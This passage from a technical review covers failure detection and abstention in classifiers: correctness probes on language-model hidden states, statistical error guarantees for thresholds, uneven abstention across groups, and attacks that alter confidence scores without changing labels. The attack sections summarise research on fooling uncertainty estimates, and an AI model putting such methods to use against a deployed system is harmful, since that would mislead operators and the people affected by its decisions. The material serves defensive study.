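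Most of the gain on ImageNet came from giving the detector the text of the predicted label. The image alone gave an AUROC of 0.787, and adding the label text raised it to 0.888. The mixture of all the label texts added only 0.007. The mixture helped more when the candidate texts were captions that changed from batch to batch, raising the AUROC from 0.889 to 0.952.

The comparison with MCM is uneven because ViLU learns from labelled images of each data set and MCM uses none. The same labels could also improve CLIP's own probabilities. This is consistent with Gollakota and colleagues' result that if a separate estimator outperforms a classifier's own probabilities at estimating uncertainty, those probabilities are flawed. The comparison included only one such correction, temperature scaling, which raised MCM's average AUROC from 0.818 to 0.820. A correction that used the image features might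 do much better.

ViLU's advantage almost disappeared without labels from the task itself. Lafon and colleagues trained it on a large collection of captioned images and applied it unchanged to 12 data sets. At a threshold with a 95% true positive rate, ViLU's false positive rate averaged 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for MCM. ViLU did worse than MCM on four of the data sets according to the paper's own figures, although the paper states that it did better on all 12. The largest of these four gaps was on car models, where ViLU's rate was 84.1% and MCM's was 73.4%.

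### Predicting whether a language model can answer

Kadavath and colleagues trained an early estimator for language models called P(IK), for "the probability that I know". It is a small head that takes as input the model's internal vector at the last token of a question, before the model generates an answer. To make the training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so the best output for that question was two thirds.

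Training for P(IK) updated the whole language model along with the head, so P(IK) is not a detector on a frozen model. The training labels are based on the original model's answers, so a user who wants to keep those answers has to run both versions, much as ConfidNet needs a second encoder.

The table gives AUROCs for the 52-billion-weight model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks.

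| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing short programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A head trained on trivia transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks, and its scores were often badly calibrated on new tasks even where the ranking was good.

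P(IK) partly reflects how hard a question is for any model. Two models trained on different text were compared on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average score was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other got right. The corresponding averages for the second model were 0.477 and 0.409. The scores therefore contain only a little information about the particular model.

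All five tasks have open-ended answers. On multiple-choice questions, a model can also be right by luck. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. It gets 70% right, and one in seven of its correct answers is a guess. A detector that perfectly separated the model's guesses from its other answers would have an AUROC of only 0.93 for predicting correctness, because it could not distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

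### Probes on hidden states

A probe leaves the language model unchanged and reads its hidden state, the internal vector at one token and one layer.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) includes a test in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified film reviews by sentiment, using fixed labels. A score averaged over the logits of the whole reply detected errors with an AUROC of 0.59. Using only the answer's tokens raised this to 0.88, and a probe on the hidden state at the last of those tokens reached 0.96. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had answered, reached only 0.87.

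In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) studied probes that use only the question. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model answered correctly and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. The difference gives the probe's direction, and a new question's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction. Training on as few as 160 trivia questions gave solid results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of about 48,500.

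Researchers trained probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. When tested on birth years, the countries of cities, Olympic medals and simple sums, the probes had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.39 higher than the best alternative. The alternatives were the model's own confidence, stated as a percentage, and predictors that read another model's description of the question. No method worked well on GSM8K.

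The researchers conclude that correctness on facts and on arithmetic may lie along different directions. But the probe's largest advantage was on simple sums, so the difficulty may instead come from problems that take several steps. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) supports this for the related task of judging whether statements are true. It found that probes transferred much less well when the judgement took even a few more steps.

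These results do not show that a question-only probe would beat the probability of the answer letter, because the probe was not compared with that probability. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also avoided multiple-choice questions, since a model can guess the right answer by luck.

### What a transferred probe picks up

A probe that works on a new task may still be detecting something other than correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four language models after each answer whether it was correct. The yes-or-no reply is usually right, so a probe trained to recognise correct answers may learn to predict the reply instead. Lu therefore compared correct answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed.

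A probe that detects correctness should rank correct but rejected answers above wrong but endorsed ones. Lu trained probes on mathematics and tested them on questions about film actors, and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, the probes ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher.

A probe can have this fault and still have a high AUROC. Suppose its score rises or falls by 1 depending on whether the model is correct, and by 4 depending on which verdict the model gives.

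| Answer | Model's verdict | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 5 |
| Correct | Wrong | −3 |
| Wrong | Correct | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −5 |

If the verdict is right for 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, the probe has an AUROC of 0.99. But it ranks the wrong answer above the correct one in every pair where the verdict is wrong about both. Users most need a separate detector for those errors.

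Lu also split the probes into a part associated with the verdict and a part associated with correctness. Only the verdict part transferred reliably to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Lu inserted each option in these tests as if the model had chosen it, so the results do not directly measure errors in the model's own choices. Lu also selected answers with clear verdicts, so the results do not show how often verdict and truth conflict in ordinary use. None of the models had more than 14 billion weights.

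*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) explains why probes transfer unreliably between tasks. It found that the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, so a position along one gives little information about the position along another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes recognise lies and false statements, and one transferred probe had an AUROC of about 0.28, well below chance. Training on all the kinds of data together gave high scores on each kind. Someone who uses a language model as a classifier should therefore include labelled examples from the classification task in the probe's training data.

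### Classifiers with several kinds of input

Some classifiers combine several inputs, such as a video and a record of the motion between its frames, and can also make a prediction from each input alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* that when the combined prediction is wrong, it is often less confident than one of the single-input predictions. On four collections of action videos, this "confidence degradation" was more common among errors than among correct predictions.

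Their method adds a training loss that penalises this. For combined confidence c and single-input confidences c₁ and c₂, the loss is

½ · [max(0, c₁ − c) + max(0, c₂ − c)]

With c = 0.6, c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 0.5, it is 0.1. They argue that ordinary cross-entropy keeps the combined confidence in a wrong label low, so the network has to reduce the loss by lowering the misleading single-input confidence.

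The method also creates artificial failures by swapping part of one input's features with part of another's. Their training target moves towards an extra "outlier" label as the swapped part grows. At test time, the method drops this label and uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the combined prediction.

On HMDB51, a collection of film and online clips in 51 action classes, AUROC rose from 0.883 to 0.920 and accuracy from 86.2% to 87.2%. The method retrains the classifier, so it is not post-hoc, and part of the AUROC gain may come from the changed labels.

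The theoretical argument for the method is weaker than the experimental evidence. Another input can't raise uncertainty about the label on average, but it can in a particular case. If a video suggests "running" and the motion record contradicts it, an ideal classifier should become less confident, so the drop in confidence can be a useful warning. A post-hoc detector could use the difference between the combined and single-input confidences without changing any label, but the experiments did not test this.

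### A reconstruction model whose features reveal its failures

VGGT takes photographs of a scene and calculates the scene's shape and the cameras' positions and directions, so it is not a classifier. It reports a confidence for each point in the scene, but none for the cameras. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) tested whether a linear probe on VGGT's frozen features could detect wrong camera estimates.

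They used 903 difficult pairs of photographs in which people had marked matching points. A pair counted as a failure if the estimated cameras misplaced these points by a median of more than 50 pixels. 35% of the pairs failed, which gave about 315 failures for training the probe. The researchers always tested the probe on categories of scene left out of its training data.

| Score | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, half with the highest VGGT confidence |
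|---|---|---|
| VGGT's own confidence | 0.797 | 0.699 |
| Probe on its features | 0.935 | 0.900 |

A classifier trained on everything VGGT outputs reached only 0.777 on all pairs, so the probe used information that the classifier could not get from the outputs. When the system kept only the half of the pairs with the highest probe scores, 3.8% of them were failures, compared with 12.4% when it kept the half with the highest VGGT confidence.

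The size of this gain probably does not carry over to ordinary classifiers, because VGGT's confidence is about individual points, not the cameras, whereas a classifier's MSP is about the label that may be wrong. As with VGGT, though, a probe on a classifier's features should have to beat a detector trained on all its logits, not just the MSP.

Without retraining, the probe detected large errors in camera direction on photographs of landmarks with an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.906 for VGGT's confidence, although there were only 22 such errors. In most failures on indoor photographs, VGGT instead misjudged the direction from one camera to another close by. The probe's AUROC across all indoor failures was between 0.44 and 0.48, slightly below chance. A new probe trained on indoor photographs reached about 0.91 using the same VGGT features. A detector on a frozen classifier can fail in the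 same way if its training data lack a type of error, even when the features contain the information needed to detect it.

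## Turning a score into a decision to accept or abstain

A detector's score affects decisions only after someone picks a threshold below which the system abstains. If they choose the threshold on the wrong data, the system can accept far more wrong predictions than expected, even with a good detector.

### Three sets of held-out data

Suppose a hospital has 3,000 labelled scans that its frozen classifier has never seen. An engineer can divide them at random into a fitting set, a threshold set and a test set, and then:

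1. Train the detector on the fitting set.
2. Score the threshold set with the finished detector and choose the threshold there.
3. Apply that threshold once to the test set and report the error rate and coverage.

A trained detector usually separates right from wrong predictions better on the data it was fitted to than on new data, so a threshold chosen on the fitting data would accept too many errors. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) needs no fitting, so an engineer who uses it can put all the scans into the other two sets, which matters when errors are scarce.

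The threshold set also gives too low an estimate of the error rate, because the engineer picks the threshold that performed best on it. A threshold with a true error rate of 1.5% produces three or fewer errors in 300 accepted cases about a third of the time, and so appears to meet a 1% limit. The test set gives an unbiased estimate only if the engineer uses it once, because adjusting the threshold after a disappointing result introduces the same selection bias.

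### Cost, coverage or a cap on errors

In the earlier example, where the 4th, 7th and 10th most confident of ten predictions are wrong, the best threshold depends on what the user wants.

| Requirement | Predictions accepted | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost, abstention costs 0.2 of an error | 3 | 0 |
| Lowest total cost, abstention costs 0.4 of an error | 9 | 2 |
| Coverage of at least 80%, fewest errors | 8 | 2 |
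| Selective risk of at most 20%, highest coverage | 6 | 1 |

Chow's rule sets the threshold from the costs, but this threshold can be wrong when the scores are only estimates. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore recommend a method by Tortorella (2000), which measures the rates of right and wrong decisions on labelled data and uses them to find the threshold with the lowest cost.

Setting a coverage target, as in SelectiveNet, requires only unlabelled inputs but doesn't limit errors. Capping selective risk limits the error rate on accepted inputs but requires labels, and the number of cases left for people then depends on how hard the inputs are.

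Using one threshold for all inputs means assuming that a given score indicates the same reliability for every input. If the classifier is more reliable on some classes than on others, a separate threshold for each class can work better, but each threshold needs its own labelled examples.

### A guarantee from counting errors

An observed error rate of 1% doesn't show that the true rate is 1%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, turned the count into an upper limit. If the system accepts n labelled cases and gets e of them wrong, the limit b is the solution of

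Σ (n choose j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to e

The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. With δ = 0.05, if the true rate were above b, the chance of seeing so few errors would be less than 5%.

If the threshold is fixed in advance and there are no errors in 300 accepted cases, the equation becomes (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so the upper limit b on the error rate is about 1.0%. With three errors, the observed rate is 1% and the limit is about 2.6%.

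Geifman and El-Yaniv also search for the threshold. They sort m labelled examples by confidence and start in the middle. If the limit on the error rate is below the target, the search lowers the threshold to accept more cases, and otherwise it raises it. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search tries about log₂ m thresholds. Each limit could be wrong, so they divide δ by the number of thresholds tried. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the search tries ten thresholds and allows each limit a 0.005 chance of being wrong.

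| Errors in 300 accepted cases | Limit, threshold fixed in advance | Limit, ten thresholds tried |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 3.6% |

The proof has a gap because it treats every threshold as fixed beforehand, but the search picks each new one using results on the same examples. Dividing δ by 1,000, the number of possible thresholds, would be safe, but the limit would then be 3.2% even with no errors. Using a separate test set raises the limit less. The engineer chooses the threshold on one set by any method and calculates the limit on the other, where the threshold is fixed in advance.

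The number of labelled cases needed can still be large. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1% takes 299 accepted cases with no errors, or 473 with one error. At 50% coverage, the hospital needs twice as many labelled scans. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 cases, so a system that meets the 1% limit will often fail a test on a small set.

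### How much coverage the guarantee cost

Geifman and El-Yaniv used the MSP as the score. They chose thresholds on half of each standard validation set and tested them on the other half. The table gives coverage on the test half, with the error rate among accepted predictions in brackets.

| Target error rate | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% (1.49%) | 21.3% (1.87%) | 25.9% (1.64%) |
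| 5% | 96.0% (4.86%) | 44.5% (4.13%) | 48.8% (4.74%) |
| 10% | not needed | 59.5% (9.38%) | 65.0% (9.88%) |

These networks are from 2017, and better classifiers and scores would now allow more coverage. The method works with any score. The limit still holds with a poor score, but the system can then accept few predictions.

The paper's printed limits on the error rate are lower than the ones its own equation gives. For a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the threshold accepted 3,911 of 5,000 images with about 31 errors, and the paper reports a limit of 0.99% at δ = 0.001. If the true error rate were 0.99%, the chance of 31 or fewer errors would be about 12%, not the 0.1% set by δ. Solving the equation with the correction for 13 thresholds gives a limit of about 1.5%. The abstract's main result is a 2% error rate on ImageNet, counting a prediction as correct if any of the network's five best guesses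 is right, and this becomes about 2.3%. The thresholds worked in practice, since the error rates on the test images stayed below every printed limit, but the 99.9% guarantee does not hold for those limits.

### When future cases are different

The calculation assumes that the labelled and future cases are drawn independently from the same source. Scans of the same patient are not independent, so 300 scans from 30 patients support a much weaker conclusion than 300 scans from 300 patients.

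A change in the mix of cases is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose 90% of the accepted scans come from a new machine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% from an old one, with an error rate of 5%. The overall error rate is 0.95%. If the old machine's share of accepted scans rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 2.3%, even though the classifier, the detector and the threshold are unchanged. More labelled data from the original mix would not have prevented this.

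Coverage can also shift. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* points out that unfamiliar data can make a system abstain far too often or accept inputs it should have rejected. The thesis also mentions a "suitability filter" by Pouget and colleagues (2025), which compares a classifier's outputs on unlabelled new data with those on test data and tests statistically for a fall in accuracy. The filter can miss errors that leave the outputs looking normal. A hospital can check more directly by having a radiologist label a random sample of the accepted scans every month.

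### Better on average, worse for some groups

The limit applies to the average error rate over all accepted cases, and a low average can hide a group with many errors. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five data sets where an irrelevant attribute often occurs with the label. They formed a group for each combination of label and attribute, then raised the threshold on the MSP. Average accuracy improved on all five data sets. The last column shows the result for the group with the lowest initial accuracy.

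| Data set | Task | Attribute | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Water or land in the background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Support device, such as a chest tube | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
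| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of the inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier trained on X-rays can learn to detect the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed.

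Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin, which is the confidence score for a correct prediction and minus the confidence score for a wrong one. With a threshold of τ, the system accepts correct predictions with margins of at least τ and wrong ones with margins of −τ or below. They prove a rule for groups whose margin distribution is symmetric and "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. Normal distributions meet both conditions. Raising the threshold never lowers such a group's accuracy on accepted predictions if its accuracy before any abstention is at least 50%, and never improves it if that initial accuracy is below 50%.

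Suppose three groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1, 0.25 and −0.5. On the paper's scale, a threshold of 1 corresponds to an MSP of 0.88 when there are two labels.

| Mean margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 | Coverage of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

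If nine in ten inputs come from the top group and one in ten from the bottom group, average accuracy rises from 79% to 90% while the bottom group's accuracy falls from 31% to 18%. The middle group's accuracy rises by less than the top group's, so the gap between them also widens. The theorem fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%, but it doesn't cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, whose worst groups had skewed margins.

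### Remedies for uneven abstention

Jones and colleagues' remedy is to train the classifier with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The resulting classifiers had similar accuracies across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then consistently improved accuracy on the worst group in all five data sets. But the method needs group labels during training, and it can't be used with a frozen classifier because it trains a new one.

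With a frozen classifier, an engineer can set a separate threshold for each group if the group is known when the system is in use. That works for the middle group in the example but not for the bottom group, whose accuracy falls every time the threshold rises. The system would have to abstain on that whole group or use a detector that identifies from the features when the classifier is relying on the wrong attribute.

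Abstention can also make fairness easier to achieve. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier that has to decide every case can't always meet some fairness criteria, such as equal error rates across groups. It also describes later algorithms that learn to balance abstentions across groups, and criticizes the usual practice of checking them only on broad groups, which can leave small subgroups worse off. It proposes judging a small subgroup with the help of the larger groups it belongs to, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

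Balancing abstentions across groups matters because abstaining can also harm people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that handing uncertain cases to human reviewers affects groups unequally, because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Members of those groups may wait longer for a decision, even if it is correct. An engineer should therefore report coverage as well as accuracy for each group. Showing that a group meets a 1% error limit takes at least 299 accepted test cases from that group.

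### What happens to the rejected cases

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar et al., 2024) treats the classifier as one part of a larger system that must respond whenever the classifier abstains, and the right response depends on the setting. A car that can't read a road sign can look up the speed limit from its GPS position or ask the driver to take over. If it may have missed a pedestrian, it can brake. Railway systems already stop a component that produces no output for several cycles, so repeated abstentions lead to a safe state. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its designers need a fallback that keeps it flying.

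| Fallback | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | Staff time and delay | The driver or reviewer may not be ready |
| The system brakes or stops | Lost service | Impossible in flight |
| Other classifiers run one after another until one is confident | Up to one extra run for each alternative | All of them may abstain |
| Several classifiers run in parallel and another module combines their answers | Every classifier runs on every input | They may share the same mistake |

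A common version of the third fallback passes hard inputs from a small model to a large one. This saves computation if the small model can handle most inputs by itself.

Zoppi and colleagues sort all inputs into four groups: correct and accepted, wrong and accepted, correct and rejected, wrong and rejected. This measures both the errors that rejection prevents and the correct predictions it discards. The table gives some of their results for classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. The last column is calculated from the others. The combined check rejects traffic that looks unfamiliar as well as predictions with low confidence.

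| Classifier and check | Wrong and accepted, % of all inputs | Rejected, % of all inputs | Share of rejections that were errors | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no check | 24.5 | 0 | – | 24.5% |
| Logistic regression, threshold of 0.8 | 1.7 | 62.1 | 37% | 4.5% |
| Random forest, no check | 12.3 | 0 | – | 12.3% |
| Random forest, threshold of 0.8 | 12.3 | 0.1 | 24% | 12.3% |
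| Random forest, combined check | 2.3 | 24.5 | 41% | 3.0% |

These classifiers aren't neural networks, but the arithmetic is the same for any classifier. A threshold of 0.8 rejects most of the logistic regression's predictions and almost none of the random forest's, so thresholds don't transfer between classifiers. The logistic regression lets through the fewest errors in total (1.7%), but only because it rejects most inputs. Someone who saw only that figure would choose it, although the random forest with the combined check answers twice as many inputs and is right more often when it answers.

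In an experiment with photographs, AlexNet, an older image network, mislabelled 40.8% of the test images, many of which the researchers had altered. The combined check reduced accepted errors to 13.9% of all images, but it also reduced accepted correct labels from 59.2% to 33.7%. The system rejected more than half of the images, and 29% of the labels it accepted were still wrong.

A full evaluation of abstention has to count the mistakes made in reviewing rejected cases. Out of 1,000 network records, the random forest with the combined check rejects 245 and misclassifies about 23 of the rest. If a reviewer gets 5% of the rejected records wrong, the whole system makes about 35 errors, compared with 123 without abstention. If the reviewer gets 40% wrong, the total is about 121, which is almost no improvement. The rejected cases are likely to be harder than average for people too, so the reviewer's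 usual error rate may underestimate their errors on these cases.

The same figures determine the cost of abstaining in Chow's rule. If reviewing a case costs 0.05 times as much as an error and the reviewer is wrong on 10% of rejected cases, each abstention costs 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 times as much as an error. That cost rises when the review queue gets too long. A hospital that plans for 80% coverage but gets 40% after changing scanners has three times as many scans to review as planned, with the same number of radiologists.

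## Manipulating confidence while leaving the labels unchanged

A new scanner can shift confidence scores by accident, but people can also shift them on purpose. The best-known attacks on classifiers alter an input slightly so that the classifier predicts the wrong label. An attacker can instead leave every label unchanged and alter only the confidence, so that wrong predictions look reliable or correct ones look doubtful.

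Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 predictions right, and the system accepts the 80 most confident ones, one of which is wrong. If an attacker moves all ten errors into the accepted group, the selective risk rises from 1.25% to 12.5%. Accuracy on all 100 predictions is still 90% and coverage is still 80%, so an operator who monitors only these two figures would not notice the attack. Labelling a sample of the accepted predictions would reveal the problem.

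Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe a lender that approves only the applicants its classifier is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants the lender to fail would raise the classifier's confidence in applicants who will default. Lowering confidence in correct predictions is also harmful, because it sends them to reviewers who may not have time for them. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) adds that an attacker can distort the calibration figures an operator monitors to get a working system switched off. It also warns that defences against changed labels don't sufficiently protect calibration.

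### Four estimators under attack

Galil and El-Yaniv made small changes to ImageNet photographs that kept every predicted label the same but were meant to give errors higher confidence than correct predictions. They tested the attack on confidence estimates from the maximum softmax probability (MSP), ensembles, and repeated runs with dropout left on. They considered attackers who knew everything about the network and attackers who saw only its labels and computed the changes using substitute networks.

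The table gives the AURC when each pixel could change by at most 0.005 of the brightness range, slightly more than one step in an ordinary image file.

| Score and network | No attack | Attacker sees only labels | Attacker knows the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.437 | 0.555 |
| MSP, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.553 |
| MSP, VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.208 | 0.572 |
| Entropy over 30 dropout runs, VGG16 | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.503 |
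| Average MSP, five ResNet-50s | 0.064 | 0.279 | 0.523 |

Accuracy did not change except in the random dropout runs, where it moved by about a tenth of a percentage point. A random ranking has an AURC equal to the error rate, which is 0.22 for EfficientNet-B0. The worst possible ranking puts every error first and has an AURC of r − r ln r for an error rate r, or 0.558 here. The attacker who knew the network reached 0.553, so nearly every error ranked above nearly every correct prediction.

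The single ResNet-50 was harmed most by the attacker who saw only labels, probably because the stand-ins were also ResNet-50s. Ensembles held up better, especially larger ones. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network and used a tenth of the permitted change, the AURC was 0.269 for one ResNet-50, 0.155 for an ensemble of five and 0.134 for an ensemble of ten. With the full permitted change, even the ensemble of ten reached 0.51. The smaller change is an eighth of a brightness step, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase it.

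These attacks also require the attacker to know which predictions are correct. An attacker without the true labels would need another accurate classifier to substitute for them.

SelectiveNet, which trains a selection head together with its classifier, did no better. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 body, its error rate at 64.8% coverage rose from 0.12% to 7.5% when the attack targeted the selection head, and to 8.0% when it targeted the softmax output. The network misclassifies 5.17% of all test images, so 8.0% is the highest error rate possible at that coverage and means that the system accepted practically every misclassified image.

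### Moving every score in one direction

A system with a fixed confidence threshold can fail even if the inputs keep their ranking by confidence. If every score rises above the threshold, the system accepts everything. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who raise or lower the uncertainty of all inputs, which requires no true labels. The experiments cover only attacks that lower it.

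One study trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the predictions varied across an ensemble of five networks or across repeated dropout runs. The two variances started at similar levels. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the ensemble's variance fell to about one millionth and the dropout variance to about one ten-thousandth, while accuracy did not fall. A second test mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100 and attacked the unfamiliar ones. With large enough changes, the system began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

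Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the least robust method and dropout the most robust, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles relatively resilient. The two results are compatible. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks by how well they preserved the ranking, while Ledda and colleagues mainly compared ensembles with dropout by how far the variance fell, which does not necessarily worsen the ranking.

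*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) tested attacks that change a classifier's confidence without changing its labels. The attacks had four aims: raising confidence, lowering it, making it as misleading as possible, and randomising it. The study also tested a wide range of defences, including some designed for these attacks, and still found significant limitations.

### Does adversarial training protect confidence?

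Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks that change a network's predicted label. It trains the network on attacked inputs with their correct labels, so that small changes to an input no longer alter the prediction. Galil and El-Yaniv tested one EfficientNet-B0 trained this way and concluded that the training gave no significant protection against their attack on confidence. When the attack changed inputs by only 0.0005, though, the AURC was 0.145, about half the ordinary network's 0.292. At 0.005 it was 0.570, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.553.

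Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. For two labels, they derived the probability that adversarial training leads a network to output:

z − β(2z − 1)

Suppose the true probability of the label is z = 0.9 and an attacker can shift the network's output by β = 0.2. Before any attack, the network outputs 0.74, which is underconfident, so an attacker must shift the output further to make it overconfident. Resistance to label changes also makes it harder for an attacker to push an input towards the decision boundary, where confidence is lowest.

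The formula also implies that adversarial training can put inputs in the wrong order even when no one is attacking. For example, an input with z = 0.9 and β = 0.3 gets an output of 0.66, while one with z = 0.8 and β = 0.05 gets 0.77.

The researchers tested 23 adversarially trained networks on 8,000 images each and measured the range of entropy an attacker could reach for each image. Leaving out one network whose result they considered unreliable, the average range on CIFAR-10 was between 0.34 and 0.92, where the highest possible entropy is 2.30. On ImageNet it was between 1.35 and 2.27, out of a possible 6.91.

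These results don't show how much the training helped, because the comparison doesn't include an ordinary network. The attacks could also change labels. A narrow range isn't always good, because a network with the same entropy for every input would have a range of zero, but its confidence would be useless.

A test with unfamiliar images is more informative. The researchers added 800 images from ten new classes to the CIFAR-10 images and raised six networks' confidence in the new images. For five networks, the AUROC for telling new images from familiar ones fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, well below chance. This network still labelled 64% of images correctly under ordinary attacks, so protecting a network's labels does not necessarily protect its confidence.

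Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found a similar mismatch among adversarial training methods. Their attacks change labels, so the evidence about confidence alone is indirect. On CIFAR-10, the recent method IKL-AT was 56.2% accurate under attack and the basic method 51.6%. But the formula that links AUGRC, accuracy and AUROC implies a lower AUROC for IKL-AT, about 0.93 compared with about 0.98 for the basic method.

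Sournac and colleagues propose training the network to keep both its labels and its confidence stable. Their method had the lowest AUGRC under attack, 0.107 compared with 0.123 for basic adversarial training. But its implied AUROC is 0.97, so its advantage over the basic method in this comparison comes from more accurate labels rather than a better ranking.

### What a separate detector changes

The results of Galil and El-Yaniv and of Ledda and colleagues are relevant to three claims about detectors trained on a frozen classifier, although neither group attacked such a detector.

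An added component gives an attacker another target. The experiment on SelectiveNet confirms this for a selection head trained with the classifier. Attacks that change labels have also evaded detection. Ledda and colleagues describe a dropout-based check that caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images with a 1% false alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner then evaded it 98% of the time in 2017, but they had to change the images much more.

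A detector that reads the classifier's features can inherit their faults. In SelectiveNet, an attack on the softmax output misled the selection head at least as badly as a direct attack on the head, at the largest change tested. A detector on frozen features probably has much the same weakness, though this is an inference. An attacker might also be able to change such a detector's score without changing the label or the MSP, because when a network has fewer logits than features, some changes to the features leave every logit the same. Only an experiment could show whether small changes to a photograph can produce these changes in the features.

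A detector with its own encoder may not share the classifier's weak points. These studies did not test this directly, but the closest evidence comes from attacks computed on stand-in networks. Changes computed on other ResNet-50s raised the ensemble's AURC from 0.064 to 0.279, while changes computed on different architectures raised it to 0.182. Using a different architecture therefore gave some, but far from complete, protection against an attacker who didn't know the network. ConfidNet's second encoder starts as a copy of the classifier's, so it would probably benefit less. A detector that also uses patient records should be harder to mislead by altering the scan alone, but these studies did not test that either.

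### When the operator lowers the confidence

The system's own operator may manipulate the confidence scores. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but could attract a regulator's attention by refusing them openly. Because the lender controls the model, it can make the model less confident about these applicants without tampering with their applications. The system then abstains and sends them into a long and demanding review.

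The researchers altered models this way and measured the effect. The last column gives the gap between confidence and accuracy in the confidence bin where the chosen group ended up.

| Task | Group chosen | Share of data | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Gap in that bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
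| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Objects in 20 broad classes | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

Accuracy within the chosen groups hardly changed either, so an accuracy audit would miss the manipulation. A calibration check would reveal it by showing that the model's confidence is far below its accuracy, as when it gives a group of applicants a confidence of 0.6 but classifies 94% of them correctly.

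### Checking calibration without seeing the model

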